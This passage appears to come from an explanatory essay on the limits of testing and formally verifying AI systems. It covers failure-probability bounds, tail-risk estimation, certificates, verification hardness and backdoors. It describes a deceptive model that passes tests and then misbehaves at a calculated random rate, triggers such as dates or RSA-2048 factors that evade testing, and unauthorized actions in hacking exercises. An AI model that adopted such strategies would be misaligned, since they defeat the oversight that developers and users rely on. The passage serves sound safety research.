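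In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger asks how likely a failure is over the model's whole period of use. Let q be the probability that the model behaves acceptably on a single use, and suppose that before testing every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m uses are also clean is

∫ q^(n+m) dq / ∫ q^n dq = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

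where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The chance of at least one failure is therefore m/(n + m + 1). For a million tests and a billion uses, it is 99.9%. Getting it down to 1% would take about 99 billion clean tests.

This starting assumption is pessimistic because it means expecting a 50% failure rate before the first test. Someone with good reasons to expect a safe model would calculate a lower risk, but mostly because of those reasons rather than the tests.

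Hubinger points out that the risk is lower if people can recover from a few failures. If serious harm takes k failures, its probability is about (m/(n + m))^k, where n is the number of tests and m is the number of uses. With ten times as many tests as uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 9%, and the chance of at least two is about 0.8%. But with a million tests and a billion uses, the chance of at least 1,000 failures is about 37%.

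Hubinger also considers a deceptive model, which behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. If it can't tell tests from real use, its best strategy is to misbehave at random, at the rate that maximizes its chance of passing every test and then misbehaving at least once in use. If the model behaves well on each input with probability q, that chance is q^n · (1 − q^m) for n tests and m uses, and it is highest when q^m = n/(n + m). For a million tests and a billion uses, the model would misbehave on about one in 145 million inputs. It would have a 99.3% chance of passing all the tests and then a 99.9% chance of misbehaving at least once in use.

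All these figures assume that the tests and the later uses are independent draws from the same source. Hubinger doubts that developers can arrange this, because it seems to require that the model can't detect any difference between them. A model that misbehaves only after a certain date will pass any number of tests run before that date. A model could also misbehave only when given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model could recognize the factors by multiplying them, but a tester can't write a prompt that contains them.

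A model's behavior can vary with context even when the model isn't being deceptive. In the hacking incidents described earlier, Mythos 5's rate of unauthorized actions in AISI's exercise was more than ten million times the rate in Anthropic's wider review. A bound that is correct for one set of situations can therefore be far too low for another. Tests can also depend on one another. A million steps from 100 long conversations may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests if one early misunderstanding in a conversation determines everything that follows.

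### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Christiano responds to the RSA-2048 problem by letting the adversary describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing it. An overseer then estimates how likely the situation is to arise when the model is in use and how likely the model is to misbehave in it, and multiplies the two. The overseer can't get the second estimate by running the model, so it has to study how the network works inside.

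The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has tried to turn this into a calculation. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a model whose actions pass through a second network that flags catastrophes. Together, the two form a larger network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate how often the output is 1 without finding any input that makes it 1.

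Suppose the detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all too large at once. If each is too large 1% of the time, and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible amount of sampling could measure this rate. But the estimate depends heavily on independence. If the 20 conditions always occurred together, the probability would be 1%.

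One of the methods works through the network one layer at a time. It starts with a bell curve describing the inputs, calculates the average and spread of the first layer's outputs, and replaces their true distribution with a bell curve with the same average and spread. It repeats this for each layer until it reaches the detector.

The replacement can badly distort the estimated probabilities of rare events. For example, if a single unit outputs max(0, z), where z follows a standard bell curve, its output exceeds 4 about 3 times in 100,000. A bell curve with the same mean (0.40) and standard deviation (0.58) puts that probability at about 3 in 10 billion, some 90,000 times too low. The Alignment Research Center recognizes that a method that fits typical behavior well may miss the features that matter for catastrophes. In its experiments up to then, its methods had not beaten importance sampling,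 which tests unusual inputs more often than they would occur and then corrects for the difference.

The estimates may be useful even if they are inaccurate. A deceptive model should cause catastrophes far more often than a benign one, because it occasionally misjudges whether it is in a test. A benign model would have to carry out a complicated harmful plan by accident. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 could still be enough to tell the two apart if their true rates differ by much more.

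### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes a more empirical approach. A single answer is either harmful or not, but each prompt has some probability of getting a harmful answer, which researchers can measure even when it is tiny. For one specific harmful answer, they can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the model to give that answer.

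Jones and colleagues rank the tested prompts by p and examine how p grows among the riskiest ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that −ln(−ln p) should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of a prompt's rarity. This means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time prompts become ten times rarer. They fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to rarer prompts. The numbers in this example are invented, and the factor is one half.

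| Rarity of the prompt | −ln p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 | 0.0006% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 0.25% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% | Extrapolated |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 22% | Extrapolated |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no harmful answer. But according to the extrapolation, a set of 100,000 prompts would probably include one that gets a harmful answer about a fifth of the time.

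To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000.

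The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the riskiest ones, underestimated it 72% of the time. In a more realistic test, which sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers repeatedly, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one request would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

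Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, which is the gap between a million tests and a billion uses. They also took the tested and forecast prompts from the same source. They acknowledge that real attackers adjust their prompts to the model's answers, so the method, like the simple bound, doesn't cover uses that differ in kind from the tests.

### Which boundaries allow extrapolation

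Extrapolation works when the same rule governs common and rare cases, as it does with a flat boundary. If noise with σ = 0.1 makes a model fail 1% of the time, the flat-boundary formula implies that halving the noise should reduce the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million. A tester can therefore use a few thousand trials at the higher noise level to estimate a failure rate that would take millions of trials to measure directly.

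Testers could also forecast the failure rate under fine interleaving. If the rate scaled with an uncertainty exponent of 0.08, halving the noise would lower it only from 1% to 0.95%. Ordinary testing would reveal this, because failures would keep appearing at every noise level. Interleaving is mainly a problem for testers who want to infer from one safe input, or one safe set of weights, that its neighbors are safe.

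Extrapolation is hardest when failures occupy a small, isolated region of inputs with a sharp boundary. A model that misbehaves only when its prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048 may assign practically zero probability to harmful answers on every other prompt, so its riskiest tested prompts show no trend leading to the trigger. This can happen even if a wide gap separates acceptable and unacceptable inputs almost everywhere. A gap around the tested inputs therefore does not imply reliable extrapolation, or vice versa.

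### Certificates from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no input, or no change below a given size, produces a stated failure. Randomized smoothing produces one for almost any network by changing how the network answers. The developer makes many copies of a picture x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them, and takes the most common label as the answer.

Suppose the most common label has a share p of the votes, with p above one half. If someone now moves the picture by a distance d, the share falls furthest when the boundary is flat and the move heads straight toward it. So for any shape of boundary, the new share is at least

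Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell curve falls below a given value. This stays above one half as long as d is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The label therefore can't change within the radius R. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.58. By comparison, the noise has a length of about 97 for a 224 × 224 pixel color picture.

The developer has to estimate p by sampling, so the 3/n bound applies again. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is above 99.997% with 95% confidence, and R is about 4σ. A thousand times as many copies would raise R only to about 5.4σ. More noise would increase the radius but make the picture harder to recognize. The certificate covers only the vote, so the original network may still fail within the radius.

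Chen and colleagues apply the same theorem to weights. They add noise to all of a model's weights and measure its score, which is the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that the noisy model handles safely. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance d, using the old score as p in the formula above gives a lower limit on the new score. This limit holds for every direction, including the harmful ones that random tests miss.

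For Qwen2.5-7B, a score of at least 90% was established at σ = 0.003. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the guaranteed score falls to 50% at a distance of 1.28σ, or about 0.0038. Spread evenly over 7 billion weights, that distance is a change of about 0.00000005 per weight.

Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much further. With Adam, the most common training algorithm, the first step changes nearly every weight by about the learning rate. At a typical learning rate of 0.00001, a single step that updates all the weights moves the model a distance of about 0.84, more than 200 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 50%. Keeping even a 50% guarantee after that step would require noise of about σ = 0.65, which is far larger than a typical weight and would destroy the model.

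The certificate is therefore of little practical use at present, though it is mathematically correct. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose and propose training models to tolerate more noise. They trained a small model (127 million weights) this way, with noise of σ = 0.01, and it lost less of its ability in later fine-tuning. The certified distance at that noise level is still only about 0.013, so the benefit they observed is much larger than the theorem can guarantee.

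They also derive an approximate bound for changes to prompts, using the link between weight changes and input changes described earlier. The bound is useful for tokens that the model represents almost identically, such as a word with and without a space before it. It doesn't cover attacks that change the number of tokens, as most jailbreaks do.

### Exact verification

An exact verifier examines the network itself, and either proves that no input in a given range causes a failure or finds one that does. Most such tools handle ReLU networks. Once the tool fixes which units are on and which are off (outputting 0), the network is linear, and a standard method can check it quickly. But N units can have up to 2^N on-off patterns, so verifiers try to rule out many at once.

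In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of networks built to help drones avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 units, which have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible on-off patterns. Tools improved quickly, and by 2022 an annual competition for verifiers included an image classifier with 138 million weights. The leading tools could settle some questions about how it handled very small changes to a single picture. Each of these proofs covered only those small changes, whereas a certificate that a language model is acceptable in the strict sense would have to cover every prompt.

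Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Another NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula. A clause might be "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true".

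A small network can encode any such formula. Let each input xᵢ be a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the clause above, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − [x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃]),

which is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if all three parts are false. To discourage values between true and false, it adds max(0, xᵢ − ½) + max(0, ½ − xᵢ) for each variable. This reaches its maximum of ½ only when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1.

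If the formula has c clauses and k variables, the output can reach c + k/2 exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Otherwise it stays at least 1 lower. A tool that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach c + k/2 could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. A failing input is easy to check once found, but proving that none exists is coNP-complete.

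Unless P = NP, no algorithm can verify every ReLU network in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size. This is a worst-case result, and networks trained for ordinary tasks may be much easier to verify. It also isn't evidence of fine interleaving, because the output of the network above changes gradually with its inputs. The problem is hard because there are 2^k combinations of true and false to consider.

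### What the refuted hypothesis supported

If verification is NP-complete and P ≠ NP, the time it takes must grow faster than any polynomial, but it could still grow much more slowly than 2^n. Researchers who wanted stronger lower bounds often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026 with an algorithm found by one of its models. The algorithm's running time is 2 to the power of n · log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes ETH, with an algorithm that counts the solutions as well. Both companies produced computer-checked proofs. Whether P equals NP remains open, so the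 result of Katz and colleagues is as strong as before.

One result that loses support concerns networks with few inputs. A single layer of N units divides a space of d inputs into at most about N^d pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. With 1,000 units and five inputs, there are up to 8 trillion pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses ETH to prove lower bounds on running time, which imply that checking the pieces one by one is close to the best possible method. Those bounds no longer have a proof, but they may still be true because, as Computational Complexity points out, the failure of ETH doesn't make its consequences false.

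The refutation also doesn't speed up any verifier in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm also gives nothing new for many other NP problems, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Rewriting a network's arithmetic as 3-SAT also adds too many.

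### Yao's claims about verification

Yao's argument that safe policies have zero volume failed, but Yao also argues that verifying safety is intractable. The main theorem is that checking whether a policy's error rate is below a threshold ε is coNP-complete when ε is smaller than 2^(−m), where m is the number of input bits. The proof builds a policy that fails exactly when a logical formula is false. The proof doesn't use ETH, so the refutation doesn't affect it.

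Yao adds that verification requires exponential time, but this doesn't follow from coNP-completeness, even if P ≠ NP. The exponential time hypothesis was the usual way to justify that step, so the claim has lost its best available support. In another theorem, Yao calls verification undecidable, meaning no algorithm could do it even with unlimited time. That can't be right for policies with finitely many possible inputs, since a computer could in principle try them all.

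A more serious problem is that the theorem covers only error thresholds below 2^(−m). There are 2^m possible inputs, so an error rate that low means no errors at all, and the theorem is about the strict sense of "acceptable". The range it covers shrinks as m grows, contrary to Yao's argument that practical limits such as one error in a billion fall within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. One in a billion is already outside the range at m = 30, and for prompts of 20 words, the threshold would have to be below about 10⁻⁹⁴. Outside the range, sampling works however complex the policy is. Three billion independent tests without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion.

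Yao's last argument about verification uses a pseudorandom function, a formula with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The policy in the proof causes a catastrophe whenever the first bit of the function's output is 1, and Yao concludes that detecting this would require breaking the function. But the bit is 1 for about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose the policy with 99.9% probability. The argument would need a trigger that almost never occurs by chance.

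### Altered models that pass every test

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if unforgeable digital signatures exist, no efficient test that only queries a model can distinguish certain deliberately altered models from unaltered ones. Nobody has proved that such signatures exist, and they can't exist if P = NP, but the security of much of the internet depends on them.

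The theorem rules out a general test for sabotage based on a model's answers. It concerns models that someone has altered with great care, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces similar models. A developer who controls the training data, the code and the computers has more reason to trust a model than a customer who can access only the finished model.

It may also be possible to repair a model without finding out whether anyone has altered it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods for doing this when the correct answers nearly follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial.

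For example, if f is linear, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The user can pick a random r, ask the model about x + r and r, and subtract, which avoids asking about x itself, since x may contain a trigger. When r is spread widely enough, both questions look random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random questions, the result is right at least 98% of the time, and repeating the process with new values of r makes an error much less likely.

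Randomized smoothing uses randomness for a similar purpose, but it protects only against changes that are small compared with the noise. Both methods need a way to recover the right answer from altered questions. Nobody knows an exact rule for doing this in open-ended language, where adding random words to a request can change the right answer.

### Properties that hold with room to spare

Christiano replies to worries about complexity that a developer can choose an easy property that the model satisfies with some slack, and can train the model to make the proof easier. The developer therefore doesn't have to verify whatever network comes out of training.

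Slack helps because fast verification methods are imprecise. One method passes a range of possible values through the network instead of a single input. Take the function

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.1)

for x between 0 and 1. Its true output is never above 0.1. But the first term can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the second anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and the method ignores the fact that they rise together. It therefore proves only that the output is at most 1. If harm begins at 2, this crude bound is enough. If harm begins at 0.5, the function is just as safe, but the method can't prove it.

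Training a network to be easy to verify can remove the imprecision. The function 0.1 − max(0, 0.1 − x) gives exactly the same outputs, but the same method finds its correct limit of 0.1. Two networks can therefore behave identically on every input while one is much easier to verify. Developers can favor the easier form by adding the provable bound to the training loss.

Slack is not enough if the model is hard to check. In the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, the output either reaches c + k/2 or stays at least 1 below it. If we add a final unit that subtracts c + k/2 − 1, replaces negative results with 0 and multiplies by 1,000, the output either reaches 1,000 or is always 0. A network whose output is always 0 has a lot of slack, but telling it apart from one whose output reaches 1,000 is still as hard as 3-SAT. Christiano's proposal therefore requires training to find high-performing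 models that are also easy to check.

The proof behind the box of safe weights described earlier used ranges in this way, but only on small tasks. If every high-performing model had failures extremely close to its ordinary inputs, an imprecise method would have no room for error. A wide safety margin like the one Christiano recommends for training would also make verification easier.

A proof also needs a precise statement of what it should rule out, and nobody has a formula for "catastrophic". Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the standard. The developer would try to prove that the fast model being deployed never does anything the slow one would classify as catastrophic. The slow model wouldn't have to run during use, so it could be far more thorough than a filter that checks every answer. But the proof would have to cover both models, and any mistake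 in the slow model's classifications would carry over into the guarantee.
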